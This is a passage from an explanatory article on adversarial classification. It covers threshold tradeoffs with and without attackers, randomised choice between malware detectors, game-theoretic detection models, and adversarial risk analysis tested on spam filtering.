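Here q is the natural logarithm of the number of harmless inputs per malicious one. If the two classes are equally common, q is zero, so both thresholds are zero and the same classifier is best in both conditions. Otherwise, the thresholds differ, and no classifier is best in both.

One of the researchers' examples has 20% of inputs in the smaller class, μ = 1 and ε = 0.5. Treating the smaller class as malicious, their formulas give these results:

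| Threshold | Error rate, no attacker | Error rate, attacker | Unaltered malicious inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (best without an attacker) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 62% |
| 1.39 (best with an attacker) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 35% |

The more robust classifier flags fewer inputs because the attack brings the two classes closer together. The number is then weaker evidence, so the fact that most inputs are harmless carries more weight. The model also treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. A security team that considers misses worse would get lower thresholds in both conditions.

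Thresholds between 0.69 and 1.39 make up the Pareto front for this problem. Within that range, any change that improves performance against an attacker worsens it when there is none, and vice versa. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier, however complex, some threshold does at least as well both with and without an attacker, so more data, more computing power or a deeper neural network can't remove this tradeoff. For image classifiers, by contrast, Tramèr suspects that a lack of data is the main obstacle to robustness.

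The result for equally common classes may not apply to malware detection, because the attacker in this model can also alter harmless inputs. Attackers trying to get malware past a detector have no reason to do that. If the attacker can shift only malicious inputs, recalculating with the same numbers moves the best threshold under attack from 0 to −0.25 for equal classes, so there is a trade-off between performance with and without an attack. With 20% malicious inputs, the best threshold under attack is 0.67, almost the same as the best clean threshold of 0.69. The attack makes it worthwhile to flag lower numbers, but it also weakens the evidence, and in this example the two effects nearly cancel. A team therefore can't tell from class balance alone whether it faces a trade-off or how severe it will be.

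### Attackers who respond to the choice

The calculations so far use the same p for every detector. But attackers have more reason to alter files if the team deploys A than if it deploys B, so each detector should have its own probability of attack. B misses 200 files whatever the attackers do, so the choice between A and B depends only on the chance of attack if the team deploys A. A is the better choice if that chance is below 18%.

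Altering a file makes it 85 percentage points more likely to get past A, so an attacker who knows the team uses A will alter the file if doing so costs less than 85% of what getting it through is worth. Suppose it costs every attacker 50% of that value. If the team deploys A, all the attackers alter their files and A misses 900. If the team deploys B, they leave their files unaltered and B misses 200.

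The team could do better by choosing between the detectors at random for each file. If it sends 58% of files to A and the rest to B, altering a file raises its chance of getting through by 0.58 × 85, or about 49 percentage points. That gain isn't quite worth the cost of altering the file, so attackers don't do it. The team then misses about 113 malicious files a month, fewer than with either detector alone. This works only if the team can estimate the attackers' costs well and attackers can't keep resubmitting a file until it goes to A.

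Game theory reaches a similar conclusion more generally. In the model by Dritsoula and colleagues, an attacker chooses among behaviours that bring different rewards and pays a fixed penalty if caught. The defender chooses which behaviours to flag and pays for false alarms. In most cases neither side can settle on a single choice. If the defender always used the same threshold, the attacker would stay just below it. If the attacker always behaved in the same way, the defender would flag exactly that behaviour. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender picks a threshold at random from a calculated range. Across the behaviours that attackers use, the chance of detection rises with the reward:

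difference in chance of detection = difference in reward ÷ penalty for being caught

If one fraud brings in $1,000 more than another and being caught costs the attacker $10,000, the detector should be 10 percentage points more likely to catch the larger fraud, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing it over the smaller one. The attacker's best response is to imitate normal users, but only within the most rewarding behaviours, so that flagging any of these behaviours would cause as much harm through false alarms as it would prevent by catching fraud.

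This model assumes that attackers keep the reward even when the defender catches them. The researchers consider that reasonable for malicious apps that make money before they are removed, but not for spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) drop this assumption and also let the defender be unsure what attackers want. They prove that the defender's equilibrium strategy is the one with the best worst-case outcome across everything attackers might do.

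That gives some support to assuming the worst about how attackers will behave, but not about how many there are. Both models take the probability that a user is malicious as fixed and known, and they count false alarms on innocent users in full. For choosing between detectors, this suggests measuring L₁ with the strongest realistic attack and then weighting it by a probability of attack, instead of acting as if every file came from an attacker.

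### Putting probabilities on what attackers will do

Games of this kind usually require each side to know the other's costs and aims, which attackers take care to hide. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, propose a method that needs only the defender's beliefs, called adversarial risk analysis:

1. Describe what the attacker might gain from success, lose if caught, pay for each alteration and believe about the detector, with a range of possible values for each.
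2. Draw one value at random from each range and work out the best move for an attacker with those values. Leaving the input unchanged is one of the possible moves.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of simulated attackers who choose a move is the estimated probability of that move.
4. When an input arrives, consider every original that an attacker could have turned into it, and weight each by these probabilities to decide whether to flag the input.

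They tested the method on 4,601 emails, with an attacker who could add one word to each spam message. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) reports that this raised the share of spam missed by a standard filter from 19% to 50% on average, with wide variation between runs. With the new method, accuracy on attacked mail stayed above 90%, or above 87% when the attacker's beliefs differed from those the defender had assumed.

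The method even did better on attacked mail than the standard filter did on ordinary mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the simulated attacker almost always added a word, so their filter could treat a message that looked like unaltered spam as probably legitimate. This reduced false alarms, but it could be a serious weakness when nobody is attacking, because unaltered spam would then be common. They tested the method only on attacked mail, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance it loses on ordinary mail.

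A team could use a simpler version of this reasoning to estimate the chance of attack for each detector it is considering. Suppose it believes that altering a file costs an attacker between zero and five times the value of getting it through, with every cost in that range equally likely. About 17% of attackers would then find altering files worthwhile against A, which would miss about 195 files a month, slightly fewer than B's 200. If the team narrows the range to between zero and twice the value, the share rises to 42.5% and A would miss about 411. The choice between A and B now depends on a guess about attackers' costs instead of p. That guess may be easier to make, because the team can pay a skilled tester to alter some files and see how long it takes.
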